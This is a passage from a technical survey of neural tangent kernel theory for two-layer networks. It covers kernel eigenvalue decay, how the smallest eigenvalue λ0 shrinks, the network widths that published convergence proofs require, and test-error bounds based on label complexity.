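and the term with the arcsine does not change when t changes sign. Averaged against a function that changes sign between opposite inputs, it gives zero. Only t/4 can pick up such a function, and it responds only to the linear part. The kernel therefore cannot represent a wave of frequency 3, which limits what the trained network can learn.

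The same argument works on the sphere in any dimension d. For uniformly distributed inputs, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of waves, and each has a degree k in place of a frequency. The term t/4 gives each of the d linear functions the eigenvalue 1/(4d), and all odd degrees from 3 upwards have eigenvalue zero. Two inputs at a small angle θ have a kernel value of about 1/2 − θ/(2π), so the kernel has a pointed peak, which makes the eigenvalues for even degrees fall like k^(−d).

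There are roughly k^(d−2) spherical harmonics of degree k. Counting them all, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−d/(d−1)), which is 1/i² on the circle and only slightly faster than 1/i in high dimensions. Bowman and Montúfar cite a result by Velikanov and Yarotsky that establishes such a power law for ReLU networks. Bowman and Montúfar also computed the kernel's eigenvalues at initialization for two finite networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR, using batches of 2,000 images. In both cases a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which formed a long tail of small values.

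In *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Su and Yang (2019) showed that adding a random bias to each neuron makes the eigenvalue of every degree positive on the sphere. Their formula implies that the eigenvalues decrease along the even degrees and along the odd degrees, but they could not prove an order between even and odd degrees.

### Why λ0 tends to zero

Two close inputs have nearly identical rows in the kernel matrix, so the difference between their labels is hard to learn. Choose a vector v with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 at the two inputs and zeros elsewhere. If the angle between them is θ, then

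vᵀH^∞v = 1/2 − h(cos θ) = θ cos θ/(2π) + (1 − cos θ)/2.

For small θ this is about θ/(2π). Since λ0 is the minimum over all vectors of length 1, it is at most about θ/(2π), with θ taken from the closest pair in the training set.

When inputs lie on a sphere of fixed dimension, the distance between the closest pair shrinks to zero as n grows, and so does the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue, λ0. On the circle, some two of the n inputs are always at most 2π/n apart, so λ0 is at most approximately 1/n. The closest pair is usually much closer when the inputs are random. For n independent uniform inputs, the smallest gap averages 2π/n², which puts λ0 at about 10⁻⁶ or less for 1,000 examples.

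Spacing the inputs evenly around the circle does not stop λ0 from shrinking as n grows. If n is odd, the eigenvectors are waves sampled at the inputs, and adding up the kernel values shows that λ0 is close to 1/(4n), which is 0.0025 for 101 inputs and 0.00025 for 1,001. (If n is even, some inputs are exact opposites, so the theorem that guarantees a positive λ0 does not apply.) The slowest labels to fit follow a wave of frequency 3, for which the operator has eigenvalue zero, rather than the wave that alternates fastest. With 101 inputs, the component that is learned fastest is learned about 5,100 times as quickly as this one.

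In high dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue λ0 can fall very slowly as n grows. If d is large and the inputs are uniform on the sphere, different inputs are almost at right angles, so the arcsine term's off-diagonal entries are tiny. That term adds 1/4 to each diagonal entry, so λ0 stays near 1/4 while n is well above d but well below d². Once n is well above d², the quadratic part of the kernel no longer contributes to λ0, which drops to roughly 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09. With d = 100, the first drop below 1/4 takes on the order of 10,000 examples. Real images are much more clustered, so some pairs can be far closer together.

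Su and Yang proved a related but weaker statement, that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n tends to zero. This would be true even if λ0 never fell, because the eigenvalues of H^∞/n average 1/(2n). The result still matters for training speed. The largest eigenvalue of H^∞ grows in proportion to n, so the learning rate must shrink like 1/n to keep training stable, and each step multiplies the slowest component of the error by about 1 − cλ0/n for some constant c > 0. Du and colleagues' guarantee therefore weakens as n grows, and the width it requires grows as λ0 falls.

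### Learning through the operator

Su and Yang studied how a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and mirrored initialization can train at a speed that does not depend on n. Their approach ignores the small eigenvalues when the labels, which come from a target function f*, have little component along the corresponding eigenvectors. They averaged the loss over the examples, which replaces H^∞ with H^∞/n and allows a learning rate that does not shrink with n.

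Their proof also handles switching neurons differently from Du and colleagues' proof. ReLU is convex, so when a neuron's input changes, its output changes by at least the old slope times the change and at most the new slope times the change. Applying this separately to neurons with positive and negative output weights gives two linear updates that bound the new error at every training input from below and above. When few neurons switch, the two updates are nearly the same.

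Suppose the target is a combination of eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and let σ be the smallest eigenvalue among them and Δ the gap to the next eigenvalue. Both now refer to the operator. Su and Yang proved that, with learning rate 1 and probability at least 1 − 3δ, the root-mean-square training error after t steps is at most

(1 − ¾σ)^t + 16√(2 log(2/δ))/(Δ√n).

The speed depends only on σ, not on λ0, and σ does not change as examples are added. The theorem requires n > 256 log(2/δ)/Δ² and holds up to a stopping time that grows like log n. If the target is only approximately a combination of the top eigenfunctions, the bound gains a term proportional to the largest approximation error at any input. For a fixed target of this kind, a width of order n log n is enough, far less than the n⁷ in *Fine-Grained Analysis*.

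The theorem guarantees only an error of order 1/√n, not zero, and its constants are large. For uniform inputs on the circle and a target made of frequencies 0, 1 and 2, σ = 0.0563 and Δ = 0.0486, and with δ = 0.01 the theorem applies only from about 570,000 examples. Its error term is about 1,070/√n. Labels between −1 and 1 have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so the bound gives no information below about 1.1 million examples, and it reaches 0.1 only at about 115 million. The constant speed is a useful prediction about scaling, but the theorem does not guarantee it for datasets of ordinary size.

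Su and Yang also trained networks of width 2,000 on 1,000 examples with random linear or quadratic targets. Training slowed as the input dimension grew, and quadratic targets took longer to learn than linear ones, as expected from the operator's eigenvalues.

Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, found a simple equation that explains why the small eigenvalues matter so little to the large ones. Write G for H^∞/n, G_s for the finite network's kernel matrix divided by n at time s, and e_t for the vector of training errors at time t. Under gradient flow on the averaged loss,

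e_t = exp(−Gt) e_0 + ∫ exp(−G(t − s)) (G − G_s) e_s ds, with s running from 0 to t.

The term exp(−Gt) e_0 is the error of a fixed kernel. The integral collects the effects of all differences between the actual kernel and the fixed one. Training keeps shrinking these effects after they arise, at a rate set by the eigenvalue of each component. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the total effect is at most

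(1 − e^(−λt))/λ × (the largest size of G − G_s) × (the initial error).

The kernel error therefore has to be small compared with λ, but it need not be small compared with λ0. Suppose G_s differs from G by at most 0.001 in spectral norm. For uniform inputs on the circle, the effect on a component of frequency 2 is then at most about 2% of the initial error. For frequency 10 the bound is 96%, so the fixed kernel gives almost no information about that component. Controlling every component requires the kernel error to be smaller than λ0, which is the earlier requirement.

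The equation also holds for errors on new inputs, with the integral operator in place of G. Bowman and Montúfar used it for a network with one hidden layer, biases, a smooth activation and all weights trained. They compared the network's error over the whole input distribution with that of an ideal learner with infinite width and infinite data. For a stopping time long enough to learn every eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of at least σ, the two errors agree to accuracy ε if the width is of order 1/(σ⁴ε²) and n is of order p/(σ⁴ε²), where p is the number of weights and the input dimension is treated as constant. The required width does not depend on n, apart from logarithmic factors.

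In this setting the network has far fewer weights than training examples, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels. It still learns the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues at the speeds that the infinite-width kernel predicts.

Bowman and Montúfar needed n to exceed p because they measured the network's complexity by counting its weights. Their later paper, *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set*, replaced this count with the number of directions in weight space that noticeably change the output. The matrix that determines these directions has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the operator of the network's initial kernel, so there are few such directions when a few eigenvalues dominate. For a fixed accuracy and stopping time, their number stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, as the width and the number of weights go to infinity. This let Bowman and Montúfar grow the width and the number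 of examples at the same rate.

Both papers and that of Su and Yang avoid dependence on λ0 by stopping early or by accepting a remaining error. Bounds that follow every component to the end of training still depend on λ0. *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization* also has a counterpart to Theorem 4.1 of *Fine-Grained Analysis*, for smooth activations and both layers trained. It holds at all times and requires width of order dn⁵/(ε²λ0⁴), up to logarithms. The factor n⁵ improves on the earlier n⁷, but the fourth power of λ0 remains.

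## How wide the network must be as the training set grows

Theorem 4.1 of Arora and colleagues guarantees that the training error follows the kernel's formula to within ε if the width m is at least of order

n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²).

This width is the square of n^(7/2)/(λ0²κδ²ε) because the combined error from neuron switching and matrix drift shrinks like 1/√m. In the factor n^(7/2), n³ comes from the bound on matrix drift, and √n comes from the size of the initial error, which the drift multiplies in each update of the predictions.

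The smallest eigenvalue λ0 appears squared because slow training gives both the neurons more time to move and the matrix error more time to affect the predictions.

Since κ may be at most of order εδ/√n, the required width grows at least like n⁸ rather than n⁷. It grows faster if λ0 falls as examples are added. For evenly spaced inputs on the circle, where λ0 is about 1/(4n), the required width grows like n¹², so doubling the training set multiplies the width by about 4,000. For uniform random inputs with n well above d and well below d², λ0 stays near 1/4 and adds only a constant factor.

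Arora and colleagues ran experiments with n = 10,000 and κ = 0.01, so n⁷/κ² alone is 10³². The factor 1/λ0⁴ is at least 16. Their networks had 10,000 neurons. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient width. The proof adds up worst cases, such as every neuron moving as far as its bound allows and every change in the matrix pushing the error in the same direction.

### A limit from counting weights

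No proof can make a fixed width sufficient for all n, because H(0) has at most md nonzero eigenvalues. Once n exceeds md, at least n − md of its n eigenvalues are zero. If v is a unit vector with H(0)v = 0, then vᵀH^∞v is at least λ0, so H(0) and H^∞ differ by at least λ0 in spectral norm. The same holds for H(k) at every later step.

Moving the weights far from initialization does not remove this limit. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons on the training inputs, the predictions depend linearly on the md weights. There are finitely many such patterns, so the prediction vectors the network can produce form a finite union of sets of dimension at most md. When n > md, this union has zero volume in n-dimensional space, so for almost every choice of real-valued labels, the network cannot fit them exactly, whereas kernel regression with H^∞ can fit any labels.

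For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a network with 10,000 neurons reaches this limit only beyond 7.84 million examples. But md ≥ n is not enough for H(0) to resemble H^∞. Among n random inputs on the circle, the closest pair is on average 2π/n² apart. A neuron is active on exactly one input of a pair at angle θ with probability θ/π, so a network needs about n²/2 neurons before one is expected to separate the closest pair. For 1,000 inputs that is 500,000 neurons, whereas md ≥ n requires only 500.

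If no neuron separates the two inputs in the pair, H(0) barely distinguishes them, as in the earlier example with inputs one degree apart. With 1,000 inputs, equal and opposite errors on the closest pair would at first shrink about 100,000 times more slowly under H(0) than under H^∞.

### Tighter counting for ReLU networks

For the training error to reach zero, the kernel matrix only has to stay within a fraction of λ0 of H^∞. By the drift bound of Du and colleagues, a width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴κ²) is enough.

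Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the required width to n⁴/λ0⁴ for κ = 1, up to logarithms. They bounded the Frobenius norm of the drift directly instead of adding up the absolute values of all the changes, which saves a factor of n in the drift and n² in the width. Bounding all entries at once requires a stronger tool than Markov's inequality, so they used Bernstein's inequality, by which large deviations of a sum of independent terms are exponentially unlikely. As a result, the width also depends only logarithmically on the failure probability δ.

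The same change lowers the n⁷ in Theorem 4.1 only to n⁶, because the separate bound on switching neurons then determines the width. That bound contributes n^(5/2) to the error in each update, while matrix drift now contributes n². Multiplying n^(5/2) by the initial error, which is of order √n, and squaring the product gives n⁶.

Song and Yang prove that a width of order n² is enough for zero training error only under extra conditions on the data. One condition is that the matrix a single neuron would produce differs from H^∞ by at most α in spectral norm. The other is that the inner products between different inputs are at most θ/√n, where θ is now a number, not an angle. The width is then of order n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴. For uniform random inputs with n ≥ d, both α and θ² are of order n/d, ignoring logarithms, so the width is of order n⁴/d². This is n² only if the input dimension grows in proportion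 to n.

### Random inputs and smooth activations

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, counted weights instead of neurons. They trained the first layer on squared loss, with inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere and d ≤ n ≤ cd² for a constant c. For a smooth activation, they proved that the training error reaches zero if the number of first-layer weights, md, is at least of order n².

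This exponent comes from comparing the change in Z during training with the smallest singular value of Z(0), the matrix whose columns are the initial gradients at the training inputs. That singular value is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of H(0), which is of constant order for these inputs. To fit the labels, the weights must move a distance of order √n. If the activation's derivative changes at a bounded rate, this movement changes Z by at most order √n × √(n/d)/√m in spectral norm, where √(n/d) is the order of the spectral norm of the data matrix. The change is small compared with the singular value once m exceeds order n²/d.

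For ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero, their condition becomes md ≥ Cn⁴/d² for a constant C. This bound is of order n² when n is of order d, and of order n³ when n is of order d². They also guarantee that training reaches a given relative error in a number of steps of order n/d, much smaller than the n²/λ0² of Du and colleagues. Their experiments suggested that md only slightly larger than n is enough for training to succeed.

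Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, trained both layers of a network with a smooth activation and needed only about n^(3/2) weights in total. They chose an initialization with small loss, which makes the path to zero loss so short that the smallest singular value of the gradient matrix cannot fall below half its initial value. They wanted to avoid lazy training if possible, so their theorem guarantees zero training error but not agreement with kernel regression.

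For deeper networks, Song and colleagues cite much larger requirements. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song required n²⁴L¹² weights for n training examples and L layers, and Zou and Gu lowered this to n⁸L¹². For 10,000 examples, n²⁴ is 10⁹⁶.

### Classification with a margin

Classification needs only the right sign on each example, and this can remove the powers of n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, trained the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Their result depends on a margin γ. Suppose we can assign to every possible neuron a direction of movement, of length at most 1, such that together these movements push the prediction on every example towards its correct label at rate γ or more. The width required to bring the average training loss below ε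 is then of order

(log(n/δ) + log(1/ε)²)/γ⁸.

Once the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example contributes little to the gradient and barely moves the neurons. Ji and Telgarsky use this to show that each neuron moves by at most a logarithmic factor times 1/(γ²√m), whereas the earlier bound was n/(√m λ0).

With δ = ε = 0.01, the explicit formula gives about 8.7 million/γ⁸ neurons for 10,000 examples and 11 million/γ⁸ for 100 million examples. But the margin γ can depend on the number of examples, n. For random labels, γ is provably at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so 1/γ⁸ is at least 160,000n⁴ and the formula's width again grows at least as fast as n⁴.

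The main example of structured data is a set of 2^d points whose labels depend on only two of the d coordinates. The margin γ is at least 1/(60d), so 1/γ grows no faster than log n even if the training set contains every point. The constants are still enormous. For d = 20, or about a million points, the guarantee requires a width of about 4 × 10³¹.

They also give a lower bound on the width the kernel approach needs. For four of these points that differ only in the two relevant coordinates, if m is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability 1/2 the network's linearization cannot separate the two classes, however the weights move. For example, when d = 1,602, a network with ten neurons has 16,020 weights, but its linearization can still fail to separate four examples. Gradient descent might still succeed by leaving the kernel regime.

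The table compares these guarantees for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000. Except in the last row, the widths omit constants, logarithms and factors of λ0, κ, δ and ε.

| Result | Setting | Guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | ReLU, first layer trained | Error follows the kernel formula | n⁷ = 10²⁸ |
| Song and Yang | Same | Same | n⁶ = 10²⁴ |
| Du and colleagues | Same | Error reaches zero | n⁶ = 10²⁴ |
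| Song and Yang | Same | Error reaches zero | n⁴ = 10¹⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU, first layer trained, uniform random inputs | Error reaches zero | n⁴/d³ = 10⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Same, with a smooth activation | Error reaches zero | n²/d = 10⁵ |
| Song and colleagues | Smooth activation, both layers trained | Error reaches zero | n^(3/2)/d = 10³ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, first layer trained, two classes with margin γ | Average logistic loss below 0.01 | 9 × 10⁶/γ⁸ |

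### The smallest eigenvalue at finite width

Most of these proofs need a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the actual network's matrix. For H^∞, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that the smallest eigenvalue λ0 is at least θ/(100n²) if every pair of distinct inputs x_i and x_j satisfies ‖x_i − x_j‖ ≥ θ and ‖x_i + x_j‖ ≥ θ. If λ0 equals this lower bound, even the improved width n⁴/λ0⁴ becomes 10⁸n¹²/θ⁴.

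For random inputs in high dimensions, a finite network's matrix behaves far better. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* compares H(0) with H^∞ in every direction at once. For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, with n at least of order d and at most a power of d, it proves that with high probability

(1 − s) vᵀH^∞v ≤ vᵀH(0)v ≤ (1 + s) vᵀH^∞v for every vector v,

where s is of order √(n/(md)), up to logarithms. Because the error is relative, it protects the small eigenvalues as well as the large ones. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, s is about 0.1 at a width of 1,000, ignoring logarithms and constants. The entrywise bound needed about 19 billion neurons to bring the matrix error down to 1/4.

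The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) then tends to the same positive constant as λ0. This constant depends on how n compares with the powers of d. In simulations with d = 20, H(0) changed sharply from singular to invertible as md passed n. The theorem does not extend to a fixed input dimension, where the closest pair of inputs on the circle alone requires about n²/2 neurons.

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) proves lower bounds for deep ReLU networks at both infinite and finite width. For n training examples, the finite-width bounds need one layer with roughly n neurons, and the other layers can be much narrower. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) covers inputs on a sphere of any dimension without assuming they are random.

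A kernel matrix that is well-behaved at initialization may not stay so during training. For uniform random inputs and ReLU, H(0) resembles H^∞ once md exceeds n by logarithmic factors, but Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's training guarantee requires md of order n⁴/d². In 2019, Song and Yang listed two open problems for ReLU networks: to prove that training succeeds when m is of order n, and when md is of order n, up to logarithms and data-dependent factors.

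## A bound on test error computed from the training labels

A network wide enough to fit any labels can fit random ones, so zero training error is no evidence that it will predict well on new inputs. In *Fine-Grained Analysis*, Arora and colleagues bounded the error on new inputs by a number computable from the training set before training. The bound depends on the label complexity yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y, the squared kernel norm of the kernel regression predictor.

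### The theorem

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, equal zero when the prediction matches the label, and never change by more than the prediction does. The absolute error, capped at 1, is such a loss. The test loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. After a number of steps of order log(n/δ)/(ηλ0), with probability at least 1 − δ over the initialization and the training set,

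test loss ≤ √(2yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ0δ))/n)).

There are three further conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ/3, a training set of size n has a kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0.
- The initialization scale κ is at most of order λ0δ/n.
- The width m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ, whose degree the theorem does not give.

Once the width m is large enough, it has no effect on the bound. The eigenvalue λ0 enters the bound only through a logarithm, so if λ0 falls like a power of n, as it does for inputs on the circle, the second term still shrinks like √(log n/n).

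When the labels are 1 and −1, the same expression bounds the probability that the network's output has the wrong sign. Arora and colleagues proved this by applying the theorem to the ramp loss, which is 1 when the sign is wrong and falls linearly to 0 as the product of the prediction and the label rises from 0 to 1.

### How far the weights move in total

The proof starts with the distance between the trained weights and the initial ones, counting all neurons together. Each training step changes the weights by −ηZ(k)(u(k) − y), where the columns of Z(k) are the gradients at the training inputs. In the kernel regime Z(k) stays close to Z(0), and the error u(k) − y is close to −(I − ηH(0))^k y. Summing over all steps gives a geometric series, and the total change is

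Z(0)H(0)⁻¹y.

Since Z(0)ᵀZ(0) = H(0), the squared length of this vector is yᵀH(0)⁻¹y, which approaches the label complexity as the width grows. The weights of a wide network therefore move a total distance of about √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y), which doesn't depend on the width. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, this distance is √3 ≈ 1.73 if the labels are equal and √6 ≈ 2.45 if they are opposite.

For the real network, Lemma 5.3 bounds the distance at every step by √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) plus two error terms. One is of order nκ/(λ0δ) and comes from the initial output. The other shrinks like m^(−1/4) and comes mainly from neurons that switch on or off.

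The earlier bound of Du and colleagues limits how far each neuron moves. Combined over all neurons, it limits the total distance to order n/(λ0√δ), whatever the labels. The new bound is at most about √(n/λ0) for any labels, and far smaller for labels that lie along the top eigenvectors.

### Networks near their starting point are a small class

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Let x_1, …, x_n be the training inputs, and let each sign ε_i be independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is the maximum of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) over functions f in the class, averaged over the random signs. It is 0 for a class with a single function and at least 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of 1 and −1 on the inputs.

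Consider all networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the initial weights. If no neuron switches, the output is linear in the weights, and the sum Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) changes by at most B times the length of Z(0)ε. The average squared length of Z(0)ε is the trace of H(0), which is about n/2. Dividing by n gives a complexity of at most about

B√(n/2)/n = B/√(2n).

This is the leading term of Lemma 5.4. The remaining terms account for switching neurons and vanish as the width grows, because each neuron then moves only a tiny distance.

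*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates a classical result on kernel methods that gives the same number. The class of functions with kernel norm at most B has a Rademacher complexity of at most (B/n)√(Σ_i K(x_i, x_i)). Every diagonal entry of H^∞ is 1/2, so this bound equals B/√(2n).

By a standard theorem, with high probability, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most twice the complexity plus a term of order 1/√n, for every function in the class at once. The main term of Theorem 5.1 is twice B/√(2n), where B = √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y). By the end of training, the training loss adds at most 1/√n to the bound.

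The standard theorem requires a class fixed before the data arrive, but B depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues therefore applied the theorem to the classes with B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ0), and used the smallest one that contains the trained network. Rounding B up loosens the bound only slightly, and the union bound over these classes produces the logarithm in the second term.

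### What makes the bound shrink

The main term has n in the denominator, but the label complexity in the numerator also grows with n. Su and Yang objected that the growth of the label complexity is unclear. If the labels lie along the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue, the label complexity is n/λ0 and the main term is √(2/λ0), which is at least 2 and increases as λ0 decreases.

The objection does not apply if the labels are values y_i = g(x_i) of a fixed function g with finite kernel norm. The kernel regression predictor has the smallest kernel norm of any function that fits the labels, and g fits them, so the label complexity is at most M, the squared kernel norm of g. The main term is then at most √(2M/n).

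The update formula for adding one example also gives a bound on test error, at least for kernel regression. Each new example raises the label complexity by r²/s, where r is the old predictor's error on it and s is at most 1/2, so r² is at most half the increase. If n examples are added one at a time, starting from none, the squared errors sum to at most M/2 and average at most M/(2n). Because each new example is a fresh draw, this average estimates the squared test error, averaged over training sets of size 0 to n − 1. The square root of the average is at most √(M/(2n)), which is half the main term of Theorem 5.1.

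### Linear and even-power targets

Theorem 6.1 gives a limit on label complexity for targets of the form g(x) = α(βᵀx)^p, where β is a vector, α is a number, and p is either 1 or even. It states that

√(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖^p.

For a linear target with α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the label complexity is therefore at most 9 for any number of examples. The main term is at most √(18/n), which equals 0.1 at n = 1,800.

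The kernel function itself gives a better constant. Expanding the arcsine in h(t) = t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π) as a power series gives

h(t) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …,

and every coefficient is positive. If we apply any single power to all the inner products x_iᵀx_j, the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Dropping every term except t/4 therefore leaves a matrix that is no larger than H^∞ in any direction. Let K be the matrix of inner products. Inverting reverses the order, so for linear labels

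yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y ≤ 4yᵀK⁻¹y,

with a pseudo-inverse in place of K⁻¹ if K is singular. For labels y_i = βᵀx_i, the quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared length of the part of β that lies in the span of the inputs, which is at most ‖β‖² = 1. The label complexity is at most 4, and the main term reaches 0.1 at n = 800.

No smaller constant works for all training sets. On the circle, the linear target cos φ has a mean square of 1/2 and an eigenvalue of 1/8, so its squared kernel norm is 4. The label complexity approaches 4 as the inputs fill the circle.

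Arora and colleagues get the constant 4 in their proof, then round it up so that one formula covers every p. The same argument applies to even powers, with the coefficient of t^p in place of 1/4. The table compares the two limits for α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1.

| Power p | Label complexity, Theorem 6.1 | Label complexity, from the coefficient | Examples for a main term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 800 instead of 1,800 |
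| 2 | 36 | 2π ≈ 6.3 | about 1,260 instead of 7,200 |
| 4 | 144 | 12π ≈ 37.7 | about 7,540 instead of 28,800 |

Sums of such targets are also learnable, because the square root of a sum's label complexity is at most the sum of the square roots of its terms' label complexities. Examples include cos(βᵀx) − 1 and any quadratic function xᵀAx. For the quadratic, the square root of the label complexity is at most √(2π) times the sum of the absolute values of A's eigenvalues.

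These sample sizes are optimistic for two reasons. First, they ignore the second term of the bound, which is about 0.3 for 1,800 examples and 0.13 for 10,000, following the constants in the proof with λ0 = δ = 0.01. Second, a linear target takes small values when the input dimension d is high. For uniform inputs on the sphere, its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.08 for d = 100, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an error below 0.1. The main term √(8/n) falls below the zero predictor's error only once n exceeds about 12.6d.

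The theorem leaves out odd powers from 3 upwards because the series for h(t) has none. For n evenly spaced inputs on the circle, with n odd, the labels cos(3φ) form an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue about 1/(4n). Their label complexity is about 2n², so the main term of the bound is about 2√n, which grows with n and is about 20 at n = 101.

### Random labels

Suppose each label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the input. No predictor can then do better than guessing, so a valid bound on classification error must be at least 1/2, and this one is.

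The products y_i y_j average 0 for different examples and 1 for the same example, so the expected label complexity is the trace of (H^∞)⁻¹, which is the sum of 1/λ_i over all eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to n/2. For a fixed sum, the reciprocals add up to the least when all the eigenvalues are equal, and then each is 1/2. The expected label complexity is therefore at least 2n, and the root-mean-square main term is at least

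√(2 × 2n/n) = 2.

This exceeds the maximum loss of 1 for every n. For uniform random inputs with n well above d and well below d², most eigenvalues are near 1/4, and the main term is about 2.8.

The main term is above 1 for most sets of random labels, so a few unlucky draws don't account for this average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the label complexity is at least n² divided by yᵀH^∞y. The denominator averages n/2, so by Markov's inequality it is below 2n for at least three in four sets of labels, which puts the main term above 1.

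The same calculation applies when only some of the labels are random. If each label has probability q of being replaced with a random one, the expected label complexity is at least 2nq(2 − q), and the root-mean-square main term is at least 2√(q(2 − q)).

| Share of labels replaced | Lowest test error possible | Main term at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.73 |
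| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

Here the test labels are replaced at the same rate as the training labels. When about 13% or more are replaced, the main term exceeds 1, and more data cannot lower it. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, likewise point out that the 2019 bound, which was designed for noiseless labels, would be vacuous with noise.

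### The mixed-label experiment

Arora and colleagues compared the main term with measured test error, using the same network and two-class MNIST and CIFAR data as in their training-speed experiments. They gave random labels to a randomly chosen portion of the training and test examples, trained until the loss converged, and measured the average absolute error and the classification error on 2,000 held-out images. They repeated this for different portions.

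The main term clearly differed between true and random labels, and it rose with both test errors as the portion of random labels increased. It almost matched the trend of the errors but not their level. With fully random labels, the main term is at least about 2, while the classification error is about 1/2. The width of 10,000 is far below what the theorem requires, so the experiment supports label complexity as a predictor of test error but does not test the theorem's guarantee.

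Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, made a similar calculation with the NTK of a deeper network. On MNIST digits, √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), where Θ is the kernel matrix, was small when most labels were correct. It could exceed 1 when half of the labels were flipped, making them purely random.

Such bounds can become much looser as networks get deeper. *Generalization Properties of NAS under Activation and Skip Connection Search* (2022) studies neural architecture search, the automated choice of a network's design. Its bound multiplies the label-complexity term by √L(3c + 1)^(L−1), where L is the depth and c is the largest slope of the activation functions. For c = 1 and L = 5, this factor is about 570, and cancelling it would take about 330,000 times as many examples.

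### Width, lower bounds and other proofs

Theorem 5.1 holds for any sufficiently large width, so it does not show how test error changes as the network widens. Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021) made this point in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* and noted that the theorem has no matching lower bound. They analysed the linearized version of the same network, with inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, and chose the solution that fits all the labels with the smallest change in the weights.

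Their error bound without noise, for a class of targets almost the same as that of Arora and colleagues, has one part that falls with n at nearly the rate 1/√n and another that falls with the width m at nearly the rate 1/√m. The second part has a very large factor. For 50 examples in two dimensions, the theorem requires about 100 million neurons. In their simulations of that size, the test error of the linearized model kept falling as the width grew, and over a wide range of widths it matched that of real networks trained by gradient descent. For targets outside the class, they proved a lower bound on the error that does not vanish however large n and m become.

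Richards and Kuzborskij bounded the squared loss without using the kernel. Their proof relies on algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the trained network only a little. The bound depends on the distance from the initial weights to the nearest network that fits all the labels, whether or not that network is close to its linearization. Substituting the linearized solution for the nearest one gives the label complexity divided by n, so the kernel bound is a relaxed version of theirs. The square root of this quantity has the same form as the main term of Theorem 5.1, which bounds the average absolute error, because that error is at most the root of the average squared error.

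The result holds on average over training sets, not with high probability. It also requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and a width of order (ηT)⁵ for learning rate η and T training steps. With a constant learning rate and T = n^a steps, where a is between 0 and 1, the width is of order n^(5a) and the bound falls like n^(−a). A smaller a therefore allows a narrower network but makes the bound fall more slowly.

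Chen and colleagues kept the kernel but let it change during training. Their loss path kernel is the inner product of the loss gradients at two examples, summed along the path the weights take during training. For any network trained by gradient flow, the loss on an example at time T equals its initial loss minus the average of this kernel between that example and the training examples. They derived a version of the classical bound that uses this kernel instead of the fixed one, and recovered the known results for the kernel regime as a special case. Their bound also applies when the weights move far from initialization. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on all of CIFAR-10, the bound correlated well with the measured gap between training and test loss.

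The price is that one must train the network to compute the bound, whereas label complexity requires only the data.

### Scoring single examples

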